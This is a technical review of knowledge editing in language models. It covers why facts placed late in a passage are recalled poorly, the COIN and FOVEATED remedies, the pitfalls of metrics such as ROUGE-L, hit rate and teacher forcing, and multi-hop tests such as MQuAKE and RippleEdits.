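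A fact's position in a document affects how well a model recalls it, apart from any difference in difficulty between early and late facts. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Where is the answer?*, where they taught Llama 2 new documents. They moved the first sentence of each document to a later position, trained a separate model for each position and asked the same questions every time. Accuracy was high when the sentence came first and much lower when it came in the middle or at the end. Because the sentence and the questions stayed the same, a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop.

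Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and found that the decline was steeper in the larger models. Training Llama3-8B for 30 steps instead of 10 left the decline in place and could considerably lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

### A theorem about one gradient step

Zhou and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce context reliance in a very simple transformer. Suppose the model should learn to predict "Grammy" from a text in which it attends almost entirely to two tokens, the relevant token $p$ (say "Penner") and a context token $q$ (say "interview"). Attention to $q$ is $\delta$ times attention to $p$. Before the edit, "Penner" already favours some other word with strength $r$.

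The model adds up the two tokens' vectors in proportion to attention and scales the result to length 1. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives each token only part of the credit for predicting "Grammy". The scores after one step are approximately:

| Text in the prompt | Score of "Grammy" | Score of the old word |
|---|---|---|
| "Penner" and "interview" | $\eta$ | $r/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |
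| "Penner" only | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | $r$ |

Removing "interview" weakens the new answer and strengthens the old one. If both tokens get equal attention, $\delta = 1$ and the theorem gives $r \approx 0.71$. With $\eta = 0.8$, "Grammy" scores 0.8 against the old answer's 0.5 when "interview" is present, but 0.57 against 0.71 when it is removed.

The theorem requires the learning rate $\eta$ to be between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1. Above 1, "Grammy" would win in both rows, so even in this toy model the failure depends on the step size. That is weaker than Zhou and colleagues' statement that context reliance is "an inherent consequence of gradient-based optimization". The proof also covers only one layer, one training text and one step, and it doesn't distinguish early facts from late ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that further steps might strengthen or weaken the effect. Their experiment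 with 30 steps is better evidence that further training doesn't simply remove the effect in real models.

### COIN: predicting from the last few words

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, COIN, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{passage}} + \alpha L_{\text{alignment}} + \beta L_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term trains the model to predict the passage, as before. The second compares two predictions of each next token, one from all the preceding text and one from only the last $k$ tokens:

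$$L_{\text{alignment}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\;\Big\|\;P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is the passage. KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A model can therefore lower this loss by making the right prediction without the distant text. For instruction-tuned models, $k$ is 5.

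The third term protects other knowledge:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \lVert (W - W_0)K_0K_0^{T} \rVert_F^2$$

$W_0$ and $W$ are the edited matrix before and after training, and the columns of $K_0$ are up to 100,000 keys from Wikipedia. Like ROME, COIN uses $K_0K_0^{T}$ to find the directions that ordinary text uses most, and penalises changes in those directions.

Between the first and last positions, ROUGE falls by 22.9% with COIN, compared with 41.8% without it, and BERTScore falls by 19.1% instead of 30.5%. Average scores also rise. The next table shows how much each added term contributes to ROUGE-L F1 for the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B.

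| Training loss | AKEW, unfinished sentences | AKEW, ordinary questions | UnKEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 51.75 | 42.76 | 36.00 |
| With alignment | 58.63 | 42.46 | 39.22 |
| With consistency | 51.83 | 44.96 | 40.72 |
| COIN (both) | 60.21 | 46.97 | 44.48 |

Alignment alone helps a lot when the prompt repeats the passage's wording, but it doesn't help on AKEW's ordinary questions. On UnKEBench, the consistency term alone improves results more than alignment alone, although it does nothing to reduce dependence on context. So part of COIN's advantage in overall score comes from damaging the model less, rather than from making facts independent of their context.

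The short window can leave out who a fact is about. In the Brunoy sentence, the five tokens before "1930s" are roughly "her acting career in the", which omits Brunoy's name. A model that learns to predict "1930s" from those words alone might give the same decade for other actors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a fixed window sometimes misses the context a fact needs, and give this as a reason some decline remains. Recall tended to fall as they raised $k$ from 5 to 25, so a longer window isn't an easy fix.

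### FOVEATED: late facts look too easy

*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* starts by measuring Qwen2.5-7B's loss on passages of new facts before the model is trained on them. The loss falls steadily from the beginning of a passage to the end because the earlier text helps the model predict what follows, although the later facts are just as new to it. The loss still falls when the sentences are shuffled, so the decline isn't caused by writers putting easy sentences last.

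This matters because the loss determines how strongly training changes the weights. If the model gives the right token a probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score is $1-p$. Suppose the name "Penner" alone would give "Grammy" a probability of 0.1, and the preceding sentences raise it to 0.6. The signal then falls from 0.9 to 0.4, even though a later question won't contain those sentences. The paper calls this context-induced difficulty underestimation and likens it to underfitting, or learning too little. Zhou and colleagues describe a problem closer to overfitting, or learning something too specific.

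The remedy, FOVEATED, makes the preceding text a less reliable aid during training. Llama and Qwen models mark a token's position by rotating the query and key vectors that attention compares. These keys are separate from the MLP keys in ROME. The rotation makes the attention score between the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ depend on the distance between them. While the model trains on one sentence, FOVEATED treats the prompt and each earlier sentence as a block $b$ and moves the keys in each block by a random number of positions:

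$$D_b = \mathrm{round}(\epsilon_b), \qquad \epsilon_b \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The score between $t$ and a token $s$ in that block then depends on $s + D_b - t$ instead of $s - t$. The sentence being trained keeps its own positions. For the Penner sentence about the Grammy, one training step might move the sentence about the singers forward by one position and the interview back by two, and the next step would draw new shifts. After the edit, all positions return to normal, so the method adds no computation when someone uses the model.

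Editors such as μKE and UnKE need an extra stage because they search for hidden states before changing weights. FOVEATED first finds a target hidden state for each sentence, with shifted context, and writes these targets into layers 4 to 6. The original editor then writes the whole passage into layer 7. FOVEATED takes this plan from FABLE but needs no generated questions and answers.

The tests cover all 30 combinations of five editors, two models and three sets of passages. Atomic ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's short answers and the correct ones, rises in all 30, by 4.4 points on average. Recitation hardly changes when the model is given the original query, but improves by 8.4 points on average when the query is paraphrased. The extra computation lengthens each edit from 3.1 to 13.7 seconds for fine-tuning and from 5.7 to 21.3 seconds for μKE.

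Two ablations show that recitation and recall of single facts can come apart. The first uses μKE on Qwen2.5.

| Version | Recitation, original query | Recitation, paraphrase | Atomic ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| μKE | 98.5 | 82.1 | 24.6 |
| Two stages, no shifts | 99.6 | 70.3 | 25.1 |
| Sentences only | 40.1 | 38.5 | 25.1 |
| Passage first, then sentences | 48.9 | 48.9 | 29.1 |
| Sentences first, then passage | 99.9 | 85.5 | 29.5 |

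The order of writing hardly affects the single facts, but it determines whether the model can recite the passage. This is likely because layers 4 to 6 feed into layer 7, so if they change after the passage is in place, layer 7 no longer receives the input it was trained on. The second ablation varies the size of the shifts in ordinary fine-tuning. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 4 cuts recitation from 99.4 to 56.2 and raises atomic ROUGE-L slightly, to 26.3.

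### Do the two explanations conflict?

The two accounts largely agree on the mechanism: during training, the model relies partly on the preceding text to predict a fact late in the passage, and it fails when that text is gone. Both also aim to make the model rely less on that text. FOVEATED improves a simplified version of COIN, raising its atomic ROUGE-L on UnKEBench's passages from 36.8 to 43.9 for Qwen2.5.

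The explanations differ on whether an ordinary edit stores the late facts in the model. Zhou and colleagues hold that it does, but that the facts are tied to their context. If the only problem were a weak training signal, more training steps should help, and in their experiment they didn't. This doesn't refute the other explanation, because the extra steps supply the same helpful context and so the same weak signal.

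Some results do suggest simple undertraining. On Llama 3.1, the simplified COIN and ordinary fine-tuning use the same learning rate and number of steps, and the alignment loss raises atomic ROUGE-L only from 35.3 to 36.8. On Qwen2.5, the gap is much wider, 23.2 against 36.8, but the simplified COIN also uses five times the learning rate, so much of its advantage there may come from stronger training.

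FOVEATED's own results by position fit its explanation less well. If a weak signal affects late facts most, the method should help them most. The table shows the percentage of each correct answer's words that Qwen2.5 reproduces in order, for the first and fifth questions about each UnKEBench passage. The questions roughly follow the passage's order.

| Editor | First question | With FOVEATED | Fifth question | With FOVEATED |
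|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59.3 | 85.0 | 38.4 | 54.1 |
| Simplified COIN | 65.9 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 46.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.8 | 40.3 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| μKE | 37.2 | 52.6 | 29.1 | 40.4 |
| UnKE | 36.4 | 53.3 | 29.8 | 40.8 |

FOVEATED improves recall everywhere but does not reduce the decline from the first question to the fifth. In every row, the first question gains more than the fifth. With LoRA, recall falls by 35% between the two questions without FOVEATED and by 36% with it.

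One possible reason is that FOVEATED also shifts the editing query, which comes before every sentence, including the first. It may help mainly by making recall of the facts depend less on that query, which would also explain the better results on paraphrases. Another possibility is that any mild noise in the context helps. At $\sigma = 0.5$, more than two thirds of the blocks don't move and nearly all the others move by one position, so the model can surely still use the context, yet fine-tuning's atomic ROUGE-L rises from 21.0 to 25.2. Saito and colleagues got a similar benefit by replacing some of the input tokens with random ones while still training the model to predict the original text. This cruder noise greatly improved recall from the middle and end of documents.

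### Does restating the passage help?

Zhou and colleagues tried to keep facts from becoming tied to one context by training on several paraphrases of the passage, which had the same meaning but different syntax and style. Recall got worse at every position and still declined for later facts. They suggest that the paraphrases added noise, or that their shared meaning reinforced the dependence on context. Splitting the passage into sentences harmed recall of early facts and improved recall of later ones only slightly.

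These results seem to contradict *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which found varied restatement almost essential. Allen-Zhu and Li invented six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models on the biographies from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

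| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7 |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41 |
| Five, same wording but in different orders | 70 |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6 |

Models trained on one biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. They still answered few questions correctly. Their best result was 33%, on birth dates, which always came first in the biography, directly after the name.

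To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's hidden states at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, its accuracy was about 2% until the token immediately before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person with this birth date, city and university works at Meta" instead of linking the employer to the person's name. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every fact from the start of the biography, before the text stated any of them.

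This is close to what Zhou and colleagues call context reliance, and it bears on the dispute over its cause. Almost all the facts in these biographies are independent random draws. Someone's birth date gives no hint about their employer, so a model that hasn't yet memorised the biography can't use the earlier text to guess the later facts. The later facts still become tied to the text before them, so misleadingly low initial losses aren't necessary for the problem to arise, though they may make it worse in natural passages.

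The biography results also suggest why the paraphrases failed. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the wording (70% against 41%) because it puts different facts before each sentence. Zhou and colleagues describe paraphrases that vary in syntax and style, not in the order of the facts. If the order stayed the same, the Grammy would come after the singers and the interview in every version of the Penner passage.

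Pronouns may similarly explain why splitting fails. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every "he" or "she" with the person's full name, their classifier could identify the employer more than half the time well before the text mentioned it, even with one biography per person. An editor could do the same to a passage before splitting it, so that each sentence names its subject.

Neither change is certain to work for editing, because the experiments differ in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of about 124 million parameters from scratch, with hundreds of passes over the data. Zhou and colleagues trained an already trained model of seven or eight billion parameters for at most 25 more steps, too few for it to see many versions often. Rewording alone also helped in the biographies but did harm in the editing tests, and a fixed order of facts doesn't explain the difference.

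The other large difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned how to turn a biography into answers from questions about tens of thousands of people, while Zhou and colleagues trained on the text alone. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the training data mixed everyone's biographies with questions about half of the people. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. Training on questions can therefore largely replace restating the text, which is consistent with the effect of FABLE's question-answer pairs on UnKE.

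## Choosing the test questions and the scoring

An edited model can score almost 100 when asked to reproduce a passage but less than 25 on questions about single facts in it. The score also depends on the formula, since some formulas give full marks to a recitation of the passage that happens to contain the answer and others give it almost none.

### From the editing query to a single fact

For each passage, UnKEBench has an editing query, a paraphrase of that query and several atomic questions. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write them, guided by worked examples. One example is a text about George Rankin, a state representative and former city council member with over a decade in politics.

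| Type | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Editing query | What is George Rankin's occupation? | The whole text |
| Paraphrase | What does George Rankin do for a living? | The whole text |
| Atomic question | How long has George Rankin been involved in politics? | Over a decade |

The editing query is the easiest, because the edit trains the model on that question and answer. The paraphrase should be harder, but UnKEBench's paraphrases stay close to the original questions. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT redo any paraphrase whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.9. A good score on these paraphrases is therefore weak evidence about more distant wordings. The atomic question is usually the hardest, since the model has to pick out one fact and leave out the rest.

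An atomic question about Rankin's occupation uses exactly the same words as the editing query, but its expected answer is "A political figure." No single reply can do well on both tests. The short answer reproduces only three of the text's roughly 85 words, so it scores about 3.5% for recitation. Reciting the text gives the short answer among about 80 other words.

### UnFine: key phrases and the hit rate

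Wang and colleagues created UnFine to test single facts more precisely. It adds to three existing sets of passages: UnKEBench and the two counterfactual parts of AKEW. UnKEBench already had atomic questions. For each AKEW passage, GPT-4o wrote five questions with answers of at most 15 tokens, and a string check confirmed that the answers came from the passage.

GPT-4o then reduced each answer to key phrases, which are its smallest factual parts. The answer "City council member and state representative" becomes two phrases, "city council member" and "state representative". For an answer with $m$ key phrases, the hit rate is

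$$\mathrm{HR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}(\text{phrase } i \text{ appears in the output})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the phrase appears and 0 if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues describe the hit rate as a check for all the key phrases, but the formula gives credit for each one separately. A model that names only one of Rankin's two offices scores 50%. FABLE's hit rate of 53.31 is therefore an average share of key phrases, and the share of complete answers can't be higher than that.

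Hit rates also depend on the exact wording. "More than ten years" doesn't count if the key phrase is "over a decade". *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* uses a looser rule that only requires the words of a phrase to appear in the right order, so "the state's newly elected representative" would count as "state representative". Neither rule penalises extra text, even if it is false.

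The questions for the AKEW passages have a more serious problem, because GPT-4o wrote them from the text alone, with no indication of which fact the edit had changed. In one passage, the edit changes the activist Marek Edelman's place of work to London, but the passage also includes his part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, which is true. An unedited model may well answer a question about the uprising correctly, so such a question is a poor test of the edit.

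This probably explains why unedited Llama3-8B already has a hit rate of 20.22 on the CounterFact passages, compared with 5.00 on UnKEBench's. An UnKE edit raises the rates to 32.64 and 20.55, a gain of about 12 points on CounterFact and almost 16 on UnKEBench. Because the edit added more on the set with the lower final rate, hit rates on these sets are hard to interpret without the unedited model's score.

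FABLE's own scores also call for caution, because a high hit rate could partly reflect training on very similar questions. FABLE trains on questions that GPT-4o wrote about the same passage. The paper's introduction says these training pairs come from UnFine, while the appendix describes a separate procedure for generating them. Even with separate procedures, two sets of questions about one short passage are bound to overlap.

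### How far scores fall for the same edit

The next table gives results from *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* for Qwen2.5-7B on UnFine's UnKEBench passages, without FOVEATED. The first three columns show ROUGE-L recall, the share of the expected words that the model produces in the right order.

| Editor | Editing query | Paraphrase | Atomic questions | Hit rate, atomic questions |
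|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning of one MLP layer) | 99.9 | 78.3 | 23.2 | 16.1 |
| Simplified COIN | 100.0 | 97.4 | 36.8 | 34.7 |
| μKE | 98.8 | 80.8 | 24.4 | 14.8 |
| UnKE | 89.6 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 14.5 |

The first three editors all score close to 100 on the editing query, yet simplified COIN has more than twice the hit rate of FT-M. UnKE scores about ten points lower than FT-M on recitation but does about as well on single facts. A developer who tuned an editor on the editing query alone could not detect these differences.

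Training can also improve a model's question answering while damaging its recitation, so testing one ability doesn't replace testing the other. When Wang and colleagues gave AnyEdit the same question-answer pairs that FABLE uses, its hit rate on Llama3-8B rose from 23.69 to 41.31, but its ROUGE-L for recitation fell from 90.34 to 17.71.

The order of difficulty among the types of test question can vary. On UnFine's CounterFact passages, FT-M on Qwen2.5-7B scores 100.0 on the editing query, 39.0 on atomic questions and 28.4 on the paraphrase. The paraphrase scores lowest because the reply is still scored against the whole passage, so a model that answers the reworded question in one correct sentence gets little credit.

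For atomic questions, the prompt adds "Answer directly and keep your answer within 20 words", and the test stops the model after 30 tokens. The token limit makes it harder to pass by reciting the passage, especially for facts that come later in it. If the model ignores the instruction and starts reciting the Penner passage, it may reach Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran within 30 tokens, but it won't reach the Grammy. So some of the drop in recall for later facts may come from the token limit rather than from how the model learned them.

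### Recall, precision and F1

ROUGE-L comes in three versions. If the longest shared sequence has $L$ words, the reference answer has $n$ and the model's output has $m$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

Suppose the question is which popular artists Penner has written hits for, and the reference answer is "Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran". This answer has five words, and the key phrases for the hit rate are the two singers' names. The table gives the scores of four possible replies as percentages.

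| Reply | Recall | Precision | F1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Penner has written hits for Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Ariana Grande and Taylor Swift | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| A 100-word recital that contains the answer | 100 | 5 | 9.5 | 100 |

Recall and the hit rate give the recital the same score as a direct answer. F1 gives them different scores, but it puts the recital far below a reply that names the wrong singer, and it lowers the score of a correct full-sentence answer by a third. A tester who reports only one of these metrics is therefore deciding in advance whether a recital counts as knowing the answer.

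In real outputs too, F1 can be low for a correct answer that contains extra words. When asked where the biologist Kalevi Kull was born, the Llama3-8B that Zhou and colleagues edited with COIN generated "Florentia on May 16, 1952", which agrees with the passage. The reference answer is the single word "Florentia", so recall is 100% but F1 is only 33%. The copy edited with LoRA generated the correct names of Kull's parents, then added text about a birth certificate and biographical information.

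When the reference text is long, an answer can also score high on ROUGE-L while getting a fact wrong. After a simplified COIN edit, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Henry Feilden was elected to the local council at the age of 35, but the age in the passage is 25. If the reference were the full sentence, 12 of its 13 words would match and all three scores would be 92%, even though the one word that matters, the age, is wrong.

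### Why UnKE and AnyEdit can score near 100 and near the unedited model

Zhou and colleagues put UnKEBench's atomic questions to the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B after several kinds of edit. The scores are ROUGE-L.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 17.01 | 22.91 | 17.49 |
| AnyEdit | 12.61 | 19.68 | 13.59 |
| UnKE | 15.95 | 24.04 | 17.05 |
| LoRA | 20.05 | 41.55 | 23.66 |
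| AlphaEdit-D | 30.81 | 39.66 | 31.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 31.54 | 57.30 | 36.00 |
| COIN | 39.62 | 64.60 | 44.48 |

Editing a model with UnKE or AnyEdit leaves its F1 score slightly lower than with no edit. In the papers that introduced these methods, though, UnKE and the strongest version of AnyEdit have ROUGE-L scores close to 100. Both results can be right because the high scores are for answering the editing query with the passage, while the low ones are for answering questions about single facts in a few words. Zhou and colleagues say that their set-up generally reproduces the original results when they ask for the passage.

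F1 is a stricter score than recall, but that doesn't explain the two editors' low scores. UnKE's recall is only about one point above the unedited model's, and it would have been close to 100 if the model had answered these questions by reciting the passage. The model seems to have answered most of them as though it had never been edited, which is what we would expect if the edit ties the passage to one query.

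It is less certain how completely the two editors fail. Using the same passages and base model, Wang and colleagues found that both editors raised the hit rate to more than four times the unedited model's. They also rank AnyEdit above UnKE, while Zhou and colleagues rank it below. Different prompts may explain some of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues set aside five UnKEBench entries as prompt examples, so their prompts probably placed several other questions before each test question, whereas the editors had used the query alone. Both groups agree that most of the facts are missing.

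Results for fine-tuning differ even more. For Qwen2.5-7B with one MLP matrix trained, Zhou and colleagues report a recall of 71.81 on UnKEBench's atomic questions, while recall in the FOVEATED experiments was 23.2. Zhou and colleagues trained layer 21 on the plain text, at five times the learning rate used in the FOVEATED experiments. In those experiments, layer 8 was trained on the passage as the answer to a query, and answers were limited to 30 tokens. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time, so neither number can be taken as the recall that fine-tuning achieves in general.

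Changing the scoring formula can also reverse a ranking. LoRA beats AlphaEdit-D on recall, but AlphaEdit-D leads by almost eight points on F1. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B has higher recall than Llama3-8B (71.81 against 57.30) but lower F1 (30.98 against 36.00), because Qwen's answers contain more unnecessary words.

### Scores for meaning

Overlap in words is a crude measure, so most of these papers also report a BERTScore. The original BERTScore compares two texts token by token. Deng, Wang and Zhou and their colleagues use the name for something simpler. A small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into one vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

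$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This score gives credit for different wording with the same meaning, but one vector for a whole passage mostly reflects its topic. Changing Feilden's age from 25 to 35 would barely change the vector. The score is useful for detecting when a model has stopped making sense, but much less useful for checking facts.

FActScore was designed to measure factual precision in long texts. A program breaks the text into small claims, and the score is the share that a reliable source supports. A model can score high by saying little, since omissions don't lower the score. Deng and colleagues instead use FActScore on short answers to atomic questions. They don't give the unedited model's score on these questions, so we can't tell how much of UnKE's score of 42.49 came from the edit.

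Deng and colleagues also checked their automatic scores against human judgement. Three annotators rated 36 outputs from each of five editing methods for correctness, similarity and coherence. On the original questions, their ratings correlated with the automatic scores at 0.91 to 0.99, but the reported p-values match a correlation over five points, one average for each method. Two of the five methods had nearly ruined the model and got ratings between 1.0 and 1.5 out of 5, so almost any sensible score would have put them last. The correlations therefore don't show that a score can separate two good methods.

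A second language model can also judge each answer. It can accept "more than ten years" for "over a decade" and reject 35 for 25, which neither ROUGE-L nor a sentence vector does reliably. The judge still needs instructions for doubtful cases. For example, after a μKE edit, Qwen2.5-7B placed Sheffield in the northern region of England when the expected answer was South Yorkshire. The FOVEATED paper lists this as an error, although the statement is true.

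The judge also needs a rule for responses that recite a passage, which accounted for many of the correct answers in the tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues. If the judge only checks whether the answer appears somewhere in the response, a model can pass without picking out the fact the question asks for.

Answer diversity, which measures how much a model's answers to different questions differ, helps to catch recitation. A model that recites the same 100 words in response to five questions has given one distinct answer, while a model that gives a different short answer to each has given five. High diversity doesn't show that the answers are correct, because five wrong answers can be as diverse as five right ones, but low diversity together with high recall is a clear sign of recitation.

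### Letting the model write its own answer

All of these scores can mislead if the tester gives the model part of the correct answer. Some tests of short edits use teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier words at every step, as it does during fine-tuning.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows how much teacher forcing can help a model's score. In the passage, the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra have performed the work of a composer called Kathy Saltzman. When asked which groups have performed it, a FABLE-edited Qwen2.5-7B named the New York Philharmonic and the Los Angeles Philharmonic, which isn't in the passage. With teacher forcing, the model would get "London" wrong, but it would then be given that word before predicting the next. "Symphony" and "Orchestra" are easy to guess from there, so the model might get eight of the nine words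 in "The New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra" right.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that teacher forcing during testing is the main reason published success rates are so high. It gives the model the length of the answer as well as the correct words, so the model cannot ramble on afterwards. In their more realistic tests of single edits, built from ordinary question-answering datasets, existing editors succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

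Comparing the probabilities of two given answers has a similar weakness, because an edit passes if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would write neither. On MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions, Zhou and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama3-8B preferred the new answer 71.66% of the time but wrote exactly that answer only 5.63% of the time. When they trained on the new answer's tokens alone instead of the full text, the preference was almost the same, at 71.27%, but exact answers fell to 0.43%. Exact matching is too strict, since a full sentence containing the right name counts as wrong, but the two versions would look equal if compared only by probability.

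The recitation scores for passages don't have this flaw, because Deng and colleagues and the FOVEATED experiments let the model write freely. A score of 99 means the model actually produced the text.

### Checking longer text

A short answer doesn't show how an edit affects longer text. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) developed a test for this, called LEME, in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*. Edited models write longer texts, and a second model rates them by filling in a survey. Its ratings agree well with human ratings. The LEME results had very little relation to the usual short-answer scores. ROME and MEMIT made consistent edits within a narrow scope, but models edited with them drifted from the facts more than models edited with other methods.

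A long-form test of an edited passage has to ask for something other than the passage itself, or the model can simply recite what it was trained on. For example, the test could ask for a letter recommending Elvin Penner as a speaker at a songwriting festival. The model would have to choose which facts to include and put them in new sentences, and a judge could then check whether the letter contradicts the passage or itself.

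### A minimum test set for one passage

The Penner passage needs about 14 prompts. Each should start a new conversation so that the model's context doesn't contain an earlier recital of the passage.

| Prompt | Number | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The editing query | 1 | The content of the passage |
| A request in quite different words, such as "Tell me about Elvin Penner's career" | 1 | The main facts, in any wording |
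| Questions about the two singers, the magazine, the topic of the interview, when Penner began writing songs, and the award | 5 | The fact asked for, without the rest of the passage |
| The same five questions, reworded | 5 | The same facts |
| A question that the passage doesn't answer, such as where Penner was born | 1 | An admission that the model doesn't know |
| The letter of recommendation | 1 | No contradictions and no recital |

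The model should write every answer freely, with a length limit that lets it finish a sentence. For the ten questions about single facts, the hit rate shows whether the answer contains the fact, and precision shows how much else it contains. If one score is high and the other is low, someone should read the answers, which takes a few minutes for ten questions.

The unedited model should answer the same prompts twice, once without the passage and once with the passage in the prompt. The first run shows what the model already knew or could guess. The second shows which questions are fair, and any that the model still can't answer need rewriting.

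Ten questions are enough to tell whether this edit worked, but too few to compare editors, because hitting or missing the key phrase in a question that has only one changes the average hit rate by ten points. A comparison needs a similar set of questions for each of hundreds of passages. A full test should also include multi-step questions and questions about other songwriters, but the passage alone doesn't supply their answers.

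## Testing whether the model can reason with the edited facts

A model can answer every question about the facts in a passage and still fail when an answer depends on two facts it learned separately. Liu and colleagues give an example in their paper on composable editing. One edit changes the religion of Louis XV of France to Christian Science, and another, stated in a separate passage, changes the founder of Christian Science to Ibn Saud, the first king of Saudi Arabia. After both edits, a model asked who founded the religion that Louis XV practised should answer Ibn Saud.

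The edited models got this wrong in different ways. After a MEMIT edit, the model answered that Louis XV was a Roman Catholic and that tradition credits Saint Peter with founding the Church. After a LoRA edit, it correctly gave the king's edited religion, Christian Science, but named a Parisian mystic, "Madame de Valois", as the founder. If the test had asked only about the king's religion, the LoRA edit would have looked like a success.

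ROME and MEMIT may fail in this way because they attach a new fact to the end of the subject's name in early or middle layers. The edit about the founder therefore depends on the model processing the words "Christian Science", which the question doesn't contain. If the model works out the king's religion internally, it may do so only in later layers, too late for the edit to take effect. If it writes "Christian Science" first, the name passes through the edited layers, and the model may then give the new founder.

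### MQuAKE and ripple effects

Tests of this kind go back to 2023, when *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues) built questions from chains of two to four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Each chain comes with three wordings of the question, and the model passes if it gets any of them right. The table shows percentages for GPT-J.

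| Editor | New facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | The same, with reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalls every fact in 91.3% of the chains but correctly answers only 7.0% of the questions that combine them. Editing is only partly responsible, because the unedited model answers just 40.5% correctly, even though Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose facts it could recall. Writing out the reasoning doesn't help the unedited model, but it more than doubles the score of the model edited with ROME. That fits the mechanical explanation, although the ROME-edited model still gets four out of five answers wrong.

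A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore uses a stricter score that counts an answer only if every intermediate answer is also right.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) covers a broader range of consequences. It defines an edit's ripple effect as the other facts that the edit should add, change or remove. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling, include Carminowe's profession when asked what Prince's siblings do, and name Carminowe when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should give the same answers to questions that use the name "Prince Roger Nelson", still list Tyka Nelson as a sibling, and not change its answer about who Prince's mother is.

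The RippleEdits test set contains 5,000 edits. Three editing methods did poorly on most of its criteria across five models, and putting the new fact in the prompt got the best scores. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors.

### Combining facts from separate passages

MQuAKE states each new fact in one sentence. Liu and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to expand each sentence in a corrected version of MQuAKE into a short passage. The editing method is given two to four of these passages at once, each paired only with the instruction "Introduce X", and is not given the question that combines the facts. The edited model then answers a separate question about each new fact and three wordings of the combined question. It again needs to get only one of the three wordings right.

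The table gives results for the seven existing editors that Liu and colleagues tested. In these tests, LoRA adds its matrices to the attention and MLP modules in every layer. They wrote their own version of COIN, the method that trains a model to predict facts from only the last few words.

| Editor | Qwen2.5-7B, single facts | Qwen2.5-7B, combined | Qwen3-8B, single facts | Qwen3-8B, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
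| MEMIT | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 6.3 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| AnyEdit | 7.7 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| UnKE | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| COIN | 43.9 | 10.7 | 21.1 | 6.7 |
| FT-M | 14.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| LoRA | 73.3 | 32.0 | 68.3 | 41.3 |

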